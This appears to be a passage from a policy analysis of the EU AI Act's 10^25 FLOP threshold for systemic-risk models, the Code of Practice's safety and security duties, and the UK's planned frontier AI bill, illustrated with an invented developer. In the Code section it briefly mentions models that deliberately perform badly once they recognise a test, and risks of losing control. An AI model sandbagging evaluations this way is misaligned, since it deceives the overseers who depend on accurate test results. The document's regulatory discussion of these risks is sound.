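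The Commission also decided that a company that modifies another developer's model takes on that developer's duties if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Larkspur would take on those duties for an adapted version of the 405-billion-parameter model only if its changes used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one would be presumed under the Act to have it too.

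Larkspur may not know, or be able to estimate, how much compute the original developer used. In that case, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is about a quarter of the limit Larkspur would face if the original developer had disclosed its figure.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The rule spares thousands of companies that make small changes for their own customers. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, since fine-tuning that strips the safeguards from an openly released model can use a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Such a modification could still be covered by the general test of a significant change in systemic risk, but a company that relied only on the compute threshold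 would think it was exempt.

GovAI staff gave opinions to the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, which contributed to these guidelines. GovAI researchers, including Anderljung, published a paper in 2025 on regulating companies that modify models. Neither fact shows that they proposed the one-third rule.

### Where 10^25 came from

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 set no compute threshold and placed duties on all foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Advisers were already arguing for a distinction between ordinary models and the most capable ones. In an appendix to their July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a regulator could start from training compute, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. The Future Society proposed in September that duties rise with a model's capability.

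At the end of October, President Biden ordered developers in the United States to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. EU negotiators were discussing tiered rules when France, Germany and Italy objected in November to binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The three governments had AI companies of their own to protect, notably Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. In December the Parliament and the Council agreed on two tiers of binding duties, divided at 10^25 FLOP.

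The EU therefore adopted the kind of threshold that GovAI's researchers had described, but set it at 10^25 FLOP, ten times lower than their example. In the data that Kumar and Manning (2025) used for *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which came from the research group Epoch AI, only four notable models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them.

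The Commission described the aim similarly a year later in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. It said the initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

### How many models will pass the threshold

During a GovAI fellowship, Kumar wrote the forecast with Manning, a GovAI researcher. They estimated how much compute the world will use for AI, how much of that developers will use to train models for release, and how developers will divide this training compute between large and small models.

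They had two conflicting figures for the growth in total compute. Training compute in Epoch AI's data had grown 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast put the growth of AI compute at 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which gave about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. In past years, about 90% of training compute had gone to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and they expected this to continue. The largest model alone could take from 5% to 50%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values to get a range of results.

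The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

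The number of new models above 10^25 also rises every year in the median forecast, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028. As a check, Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. But they had built the method on data from 2017 to 2023, so this was a fairly easy test.

The number of models the AI Office will supervise could differ from these figures. Some of the models will never be sold in the EU, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Epoch AI's list also leaves out less prominent models, so the true count could be higher. Kumar and Manning warned that modified models could also raise the count, but three months later the Commission published its one-third rule, which for now excludes nearly all modified models.

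Even with these caveats, the forecast shows that a threshold which applied to four leading models in 2023 would apply to dozens by 2026, most of them well behind the best. If half of the 77 models in the median forecast for 2026 are sold in the EU, each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would have about one model to follow, in addition to writing guidance, checking incident reports and answering rebuttals. According to Kumar and Manning, governments can either lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff, or take some models out of scope.

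### Compute as a measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have both worked at GovAI, made the case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas they can only test a capability once the model has it. Compute is also measured as a single number, which leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "advanced capabilities". Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and university labs. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and argued that it should not decide by itself which safeguards a model needs.

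Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She considered the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and quick to change, since better data and training methods had repeatedly allowed small models to outperform much larger ones. She also thought policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker's employer had an interest in light regulation, but later developments have supported much of her argument.

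One of these is reasoning at the time of use. Many models now work through a problem before they answer, and they do better with more time. A company can therefore improve its results by paying for more computation per question, which doesn't count towards the training total. The training that teaches a model to reason does count, but it may be only a small part of that total.

In distillation, a developer trains a large "parent" model and then uses its answers to train a smaller one, which acquires some of the parent's abilities. The Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used to train the parent. If a company used the 405-billion-parameter model as a parent for the 70-billion-parameter one, it would not have to count the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the parent's training. It would have to count the compute used to generate private training text with the parent, but a trillion tokens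 would add only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

More efficient training has a similar effect. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Counting only those active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American models in January 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed DeepSeek's implications for the threshold in its analysis of the Act.

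As chips improve, more companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so the rule applies to developers who are nowhere near the frontier. In one forecast that Kumar and Manning used, chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company would need less than a quarter as many chips for the same training run after three years. Better training methods also let a company reach the same capability with less compute, so the rule can miss models that are at the frontier. Raising the threshold addresses the first problem but makes the second worse.

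This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument less than it may seem, because they claimed only that compute is a useful first filter. The filter can catch some harmless models as long as developers can quickly rebut the presumption. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and for those cases the Act depends on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

### A tenfold higher threshold

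The simplest reform would be to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this would reduce the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. The AI Office could examine each remaining model more closely, and many smaller developers would be exempt from the extra duties.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the change would also exempt some of the most important models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

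Under a threshold of 10^26, Anthropic would not have had to notify the Commission of those models. The extra legal duties might still apply, because a model that matches the most advanced ones has systemic risk regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But until the Commission adopts a delegated act that adds other grounds, its guidelines require notification only when a model meets the compute threshold or is a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The AI Office would have to find the other models itself, gather evidence and designate them one at a time. It could easily find those of a company like Anthropic, which publicises its best models, but a less open developer could release a similarly capable model without publicising it.

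Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. This weakens the claim that compute is hard to dispute. A developer can count its own operations fairly precisely, but outsiders have to guess, and the Commission can only be sure if it asks for the records. Kumar and Manning's forecast also relied on outside estimates. If those are too high for other companies as well, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the table suggests.

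### Alternatives to a fixed number

Regulators could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for an agency to plan its staffing, although the full range is 6 to 35. But companies often keep the size of their largest runs secret, so Larkspur might not know whether it was covered. One enormous training run could also immediately exempt rival models that had become no safer. And a company like Anthropic that does well with less compute could fall outside the rule, as it would under a fixed threshold of 10^26.

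Capability tests come closest to what the Act is meant to measure. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in another study for the Joint Research Centre, recommended that regulators reserve the most rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for models that reach a set level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk fields. They also called for standardised safety benchmarks, which would be needed to classify models accurately. A capability test would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's and exclude a large but mediocre one. But it produces a result only after much of the training is complete. A developer that wants to avoid the rule also has a reason to choose a test on which its model does poorly, or to put little effort into getting good results. The AI Office would also have to replace benchmarks as models improved.

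*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also from the Joint Research Centre's collection, proposes a way to measure a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it. Reach is a sensible criterion for risks that grow with the number of users, such as a bias that affects millions of job applications. It is much less useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a single capable user may be enough to cause harm. A model's reach is also unknown before its release.

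A threshold based on training cost would be easy for executives and investors to understand. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. But cost depends on the price a company pays for chips and electricity, and on how its accountants treat chips it already owns. A developer with its own data centres could report a much lower figure than a competitor that rents them. Cost also has the same weakness as compute, because better methods reduce both.

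Some advisers would rather regulate companies than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed rules for developers that spend very large sums on AI research and development. Such a company would be covered whether it spent the money on one huge model or many efficient ones. Kaplan's account gives this idea some support because it describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual models now need less of it. A spending test would probably have covered Anthropic throughout 2026. It would also exempt start-ups, which is an advantage unless a small company can train a dangerous model. DeepSeek's example suggests that a relatively small company can get close to the frontier.

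Company size is simpler still, and regulators can check it in published accounts. Most rules based on company size would cover Larkspur, which has a turnover of €2 billion. But turnover measures what a company sells, so a retailer that trains a modest model for its website could have a far higher turnover than a well-funded AI lab with no product.

Lawmakers can combine these tests so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. California's 2025 law on frontier developers combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Larkspur would be subject to the heavier duties if it had trained a model above that threshold. But requiring a company to meet both tests only narrows the rule. To cover efficient models, the law must apply when either compute or capability is high.

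The AI Act already allows the Commission to do this by delegated act. The Commission could keep compute as the early trigger and add benchmark scores that also require a developer to notify it. It could then raise the compute threshold with less risk, because the test results of a model like the 2026 Claudes would still trigger notification. This seems the best available option, though it depends on benchmarks that are good enough to carry legal consequences.

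### The Commission's review

The Commission has considered changing the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. That July, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, in line with their position in 2023. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission preferred to make the change through a delegated act and keep it out of its wider simplification of digital law.

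In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) published its collection of external studies on how to assess general-purpose models, including their compute, capabilities, reach and risks. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) deals with sorting models into categories. The study most relevant to the threshold, by Erben and colleagues, recommends regular reviews of the number and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. It is notable that Heim, a co-author of this study who also helped make the main case for compute thresholds, accepts that a fixed number will not work for long.

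*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the same note postponed work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, as *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) also reports. The AI Office would need those criteria to designate capable models that fall below a higher threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold first and returned to the criteria later, models like those Kaplan described could go unsupervised in the meantime.

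By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. One reason for caution, Bertuzzi added, is that companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them. A developer that plans a training run a year ahead cannot easily prepare for a threshold that may change before the run finishes.

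The Digital Omnibus amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold. In November the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave 10^25 FLOP, the figure negotiators had agreed on three years earlier.

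## What developers must document: the EU Code of Practice on safety and security

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties take up about 120 words of the law. The Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet them, and its safety and security chapter is 40 pages long.

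Larkspur, the invented Toronto developer, could not tell from Article 55 whether adequate protection means keeping out a lone hacker or a foreign intelligence service. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum for developers that sign it. They must defend their models against hostile insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must plan for attacks by a state's hackers only if they expect such attacks.

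The legislators had a reason to be vague. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that detailed rules on a fast-moving technology can be out of date before they apply, while broad ones leave companies unsure what to do. European standards bodies usually supply the detail, but they can take years and the duties were due to begin in August 2025, so the Code served as a quicker substitute.

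### Thirteen experts and three drafts

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and required them to have no financial interests in the outcome. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all general-purpose models. The other three wrote the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald's group covered risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio's covered technical safeguards. The group under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, covered governance, including external assessment, incident reports and notifications to the AI Office. Its vice-chairs included Anka Reuel, who was lead author on the 2024 paper on requirements that relied on tools that did not exist, and GovAI's Anderljung.

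According to the European Commission, the drafting involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Participants had little time to respond to each draft. They had 14 days for the first, which the chairs published on 14 November 2024, 27 days for the draft of 19 December and 19 days for the draft of 11 March 2025. A developer with a legal department can meet such deadlines more easily than a charity with one policy officer. The experts finished the code on 10 July, after the Act's deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties began.

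The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained sample performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and relied on stronger reporting duties. This made the Code simpler but removed some figures that would have let the AI Office compare companies quickly.

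### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory. The article requires a developer that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. If Larkspur signs, the AI Office will mainly check whether it does what the Code describes. Otherwise, Larkspur must first persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

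This advantage is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, described it as one (CSET, 2025). Signatories also accept that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the law.

The AI Office also promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission can now enforce the duties in full against everyone, so a company that signs today gains a clearer route to compliance but no grace period.

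### From safety framework to model report

A signatory first writes a safety framework that covers all its models with systemic risk. In its framework, Larkspur would describe when it tests models during development, what levels of risk it distinguishes, what protections each level requires and who is responsible for them. It would also have to estimate when it will build a model riskier than any it already has. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

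Larkspur then has to identify the risks of the particular model. Samwald and colleagues name four that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident with such materials much easier or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power grids.
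- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each one it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

The analysis combines outside information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, with evaluations of the model. Testers must try hard to bring out what the model can do. If criminals would give it extra tools and many attempts at a problem, Larkspur's testers must do the same. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly because it has recognised the test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for this work for most risks.

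Larkspur next estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can give a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable, since nobody can yet calculate with much confidence the probability of losing control of a model. But the AI Office may struggle to compare one company's percentage with another's label.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, Larkspur compares its results with risk tiers defined in its framework. For biological weapons, it might place a model that explains textbook biology in tier 1, one that can guide a science graduate through making a known virus in tier 2, and one that can help an expert design a new pathogen in tier 3. The tiers for the four named risks must be measurable, be based on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Larkspur also needs a safety margin. If its model scores just below tier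 2, the company must allow for testing errors, later improvements and users who get around the safeguards.

Larkspur can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add protections and repeat the assessment. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or limit access to vetted users. It may also have to withhold the model, or withdraw one it has already released.

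Larkspur presents this work to the AI Office in the model report. It must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. It must describe its safeguards and their weaknesses, and attach any available reports from external evaluators. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

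The table shows the main deadlines, assuming Larkspur notifies the Commission of its model on 3 May 2027 and releases it on 1 September.

| Task | Deadline in the Code | Larkspur's date |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 31 May 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | 7 June 2027 |
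| Submit the model report | By release | 1 September 2027 |
| Submit it late, with an interim report on time | Up to 15 business days after release, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith | 22 September 2027 |
| Update the report on a leading model | At least every six months, with some exceptions | 1 March 2028 |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | 1 September 2028 |
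| Keep technical documentation | At least ten years after release | 1 September 2037 |

The remaining commitments require Larkspur to assign responsibility for risk, from its board down to its engineers, and to give those people enough money, staff and computing power. Larkspur must also report serious incidents, sending the first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Developers can skip part of the process for some models. If Larkspur releases a smaller model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one it has already assessed, and sees no new way for the smaller model to cause harm, it can treat that model as "similarly safe or safer". It then doesn't need external evaluators or six-monthly updates for that model. Larkspur can also use a model released before the Code was published as the comparison, even if that older model never went through the full process,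 as long as nothing suggests that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

Most of the deadlines depend on a model's release, which leaves a gap for internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company. Signatories commit to using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to running lighter tests throughout development, but the full assessment and the model report are due only before release. If Larkspur's engineers use a powerful model for six months to write code and train its successor, the AI Office may have the company's general framework but no report on the model during that time. The report must eventually describe this internal use.

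### What changed between the drafts

The Code offers unusually good evidence of how advice can change a rule, because the chairs added boxes to their December 2024 draft describing the comments they had received and what they changed in response. The boxes sometimes distinguish developers from other respondents, but do not name organisations.

The table follows five provisions, starting with the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

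| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Before training starts | Estimate before training, notice within two weeks | No separate measure |
| External testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or no qualified evaluator is available |
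| Named systemic risks | Six | Five | Four |
| Model report | Before the decision to release | On release | On release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Publication | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, but a shorter model card can replace the full report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

A draft of the Code included a provision on advance notice of training, which some respondents feared would create a new duty to estimate compute. The chairs answered that companies are unlikely to start such an expensive run without an estimate, but exempted models that a developer did not expect to sell in the EU. The final text has no such measure, but later that July the Commission asked for the same estimate in its guidelines. The guidelines cover every developer, including those that refuse to sign the Code, so the companies that objected may have gained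 very little.

Developers told the chairs that there were too few qualified external evaluators and that requiring external testing could create "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other respondents wanted mandatory tests before every release. The second draft, published in December, largely reflected the developers' position and required external testing only in a limited set of circumstances. The final text requires it unless the developer justifies an exception, which is somewhat firmer than the second draft but weaker than a universal requirement.

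Developers also feared that having to submit the model report before release would amount to pre-approval, so the chairs made it due on release. The final text allows a further delay. Larkspur's customers could use its model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results, although the interim report must already explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. In November 2024 the chairs had also wanted developers to state which decisions would require authorisation from outside bodies such as the AI Office, but the final text refers only to outside "input".

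These changes kept the Code far from the licences that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed in 2023. Lobbying may not fully explain this, because Article 55 does not give the AI Office power to approve models before release, and the chairs could not create that power through a voluntary code.

The list of risks became shorter for less obvious reasons. The first draft named cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In December the chairs moved automated research into the category on loss of human oversight, and in the final text they removed discrimination from the named risks. Non-discrimination is still among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks. But Larkspur can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, which it cannot do for cyberattacks.

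The Act's definition may explain this choice, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. Even so, the result fits the complaint some critics made to the House of Lords, that experts on catastrophic risk draw attention away from harms such as bias. In December the chairs explained how they had selected risks in general, but not who had argued for or against including discrimination.

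The first draft required the report sent to the AI Office to be the same one the company used for its own decisions. Respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before it began. The chairs accepted this argument and removed the requirement. The concern is plausible, since lawyers do worry about what regulators will read. But a company can now give the AI Office a more polished account than it gives its own managers.

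Soder and Prović also criticise the final text for cutting whistleblower provisions that earlier drafts contained. It mostly refers instead to the EU's existing directive, which would probably not protect employees in the United States, where many frontier models are made. It still lists non-retaliation against staff who report risks to the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

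Some changes made the Code stricter for developers. The early drafts largely let companies decide what "undue delay" meant in reporting incidents, but the final text sets deadlines in days.

### Complaints about access and burden

The chairs held separate workshops for developers, in addition to the working group meetings open to a wider range of participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. The drafts give the complaint some support, since most of the traced provisions moved in the direction developers wanted.

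There is a reasonable case for the workshops. The Act lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up codes, and gives civil society a supporting role. The drafters needed to know whether companies could carry out a test or meet a deadline. But the AI Office could have held equivalent sessions for independent researchers and consumer groups, or published detailed minutes of the meetings with developers. Either would have made it easier to tell technical advice from lobbying.

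HackerOne, a company that took part, has claimed some influence. Its employees Booth and Woolslayer (2025) wrote in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final text reflects many recommendations from the company on attack simulations, vulnerability disclosure and rewards for finding bugs. HackerOne sells such services, so it would benefit from a code that encourages them. These practices are also common in security, and the first draft already included adversarial testing, so the overlap does not prove that HackerOne's advice changed the text.

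Industry's main complaint was that the Code demanded too much. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would restrict innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also said that parts of the Code went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI criticised the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

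The Commission replies that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. That is legally correct, but in practice a company that rejects the Code's method has to prove that another works. The Code's ideas were already familiar to the industry, which weakens Meta's argument. Soder and Prović point out that its safety framework resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, though the Code is more specific. For those companies, much of the extra work is meeting deadlines and producing documentation. Larkspur has no framework yet, so it would face a bigger change, and its turnover of €2 billion is too high for the simplified duties available to small companies.

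The Code's overall burden could also change with the number of companies it covers. Soder and Prović report that the Code's drafters expected it to cover five to 15 developers at a time, while about 33 models already exceeded the compute threshold in mid-2025. These figures are not directly comparable, since one developer can have several models. But the chairs warned in their first two drafts that if the numbers grew, they might have to concentrate the duties on the riskiest models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 makes that a realistic possibility. The shortcut for similarly safe models reduces the burden, but a company new to the EU market may have no earlier model to compare with.

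### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code largely lets developers set their own risk thresholds. Suppose Larkspur and a competitor both estimate that their models would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, as in Righetti's scenario. Larkspur might consider this risk unacceptable and withhold its model, while the competitor releases its own. Each would have to justify its decision to the AI Office, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk.

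In December 2024 the chairs wanted risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, in line with any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable, but the final text has no common scale. The AI Office could still issue guidance on acceptable risk, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with its guidance.

Other hazardous industries work with clearer limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, holds that an industrial activity should expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death of no more than about one in 10,000. Regulators can apply such a limit to a chemical plant because engineers have decades of data on leaks and explosions. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted epidemics, and a precise legal limit might only encourage companies to produce estimates that fall just below it.

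In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), GovAI researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies first define how much risk is too much, use this to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for their decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. The Code similarly requires companies to base their tiers on capabilities and allows them to add estimates of risk. Anderljung helped to draft the Code, which may explain the resemblance, although many developers already used capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds in the long run, but the Code does not give them that role.

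CSET considers the requirement to define tiers in advance a partial safeguard, because it should stop a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. But signatories can update their frameworks, so Larkspur could raise its limit shortly before launching a model, as long as it recorded its reasons and gave the AI Office the new version within five business days.

The AI Office could sensibly begin with a few shared tiers for the risks that developers understand best, such as help with known pathogens, and leave the rest to companies for now. It will soon have many frameworks to draw on. How much danger the public should tolerate is a political choice, and a company that profits from releasing a model is poorly placed to make it alone.

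### Who has signed

About 26 companies had signed the code by early August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
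| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

The number of signatures is a poor guide to the safety chapter, which matters only to companies that have models with systemic risk, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For a company like Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, the chapters on transparency and copyright are more relevant.

Developers can sign some chapters and reject others, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025) explained. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has made the same safety commitments as OpenAI but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

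Meta remains subject to Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. CSET suggests that even companies that refuse to sign can use the Code to gauge how thorough the Commission expects them to be. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the early signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on the list in September 2026. The AI Office has to judge whatever methods these developers present, which will probably take longer than checking a signatory's report.

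Signatories also have a continuing say in how the Code works. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply it consistently. This forum of developers could settle questions that may matter a great deal in practice, such as what counts as a "similarly safe" model, without the wide consultation that preceded the Code.

### How developers' frameworks compare with the Code

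When the Code appeared, many companies were far from meeting its requirements. CSET cited assessments that found risk management lacking at most, if not all, frontier developers. Almost none had defined how much risk they would accept. In another review, fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. These findings predate the duties, so they don't show how well companies have complied since.

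In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a template that any company can copy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code and combines sample wording with gaps for the company to fill. METR warns that the template may not fully meet the Code. A company could also adopt good wording without changing how it tests its models.

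Outsiders can compare a published framework with the Code's list of required contents, but they cannot fully check whether the company complies. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove commercially sensitive information. CSET criticised these limits because they reduce public scrutiny. If a summary of Larkspur's framework omits the safety margin for biological risks, a researcher cannot tell whether the company has no margin or left it out of the summary.

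The AI Office receives the full frameworks, and model reports redacted only where national security laws require it. It has promised to review the Code at least every two years. Before the next review, it could publish an anonymised comparison of the risk tiers that companies have chosen, which would let outside experts see how much those choices differ without exposing trade secrets.

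## The UK's promised frontier AI bill, 2024 to 2026

Safety frameworks are voluntary for AI developers in the UK, but ministers have accepted since February 2024 that this may have to change. In a consultation response that month, the government predicted that every country would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" in the design and release of highly capable general-purpose models, but decided to rely on existing regulators for the time being. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that if the UK waited, other countries might set the terms of regulation and British businesses would not know which rules to expect. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount this warning in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), GovAI's history of UK policy.

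In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the UK co-chaired, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to assess their models' risks throughout development and use, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised to explain how they would stay within those thresholds and what they would do if a model exceeded them. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI.

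The EU's Code of Practice, which came a year later, contains much the same commitments. But no UK authority can demand a Seoul signatory's test results or fine it. If Larkspur, the invented Toronto developer, had signed in Seoul and then released a model above its own threshold, it would have broken its commitment without breaking UK law.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised to change this with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, said ministers would seek to "place requirements" on these developers. But the government did not commit to a bill in that parliamentary session.

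### A narrow bill with the details left for later

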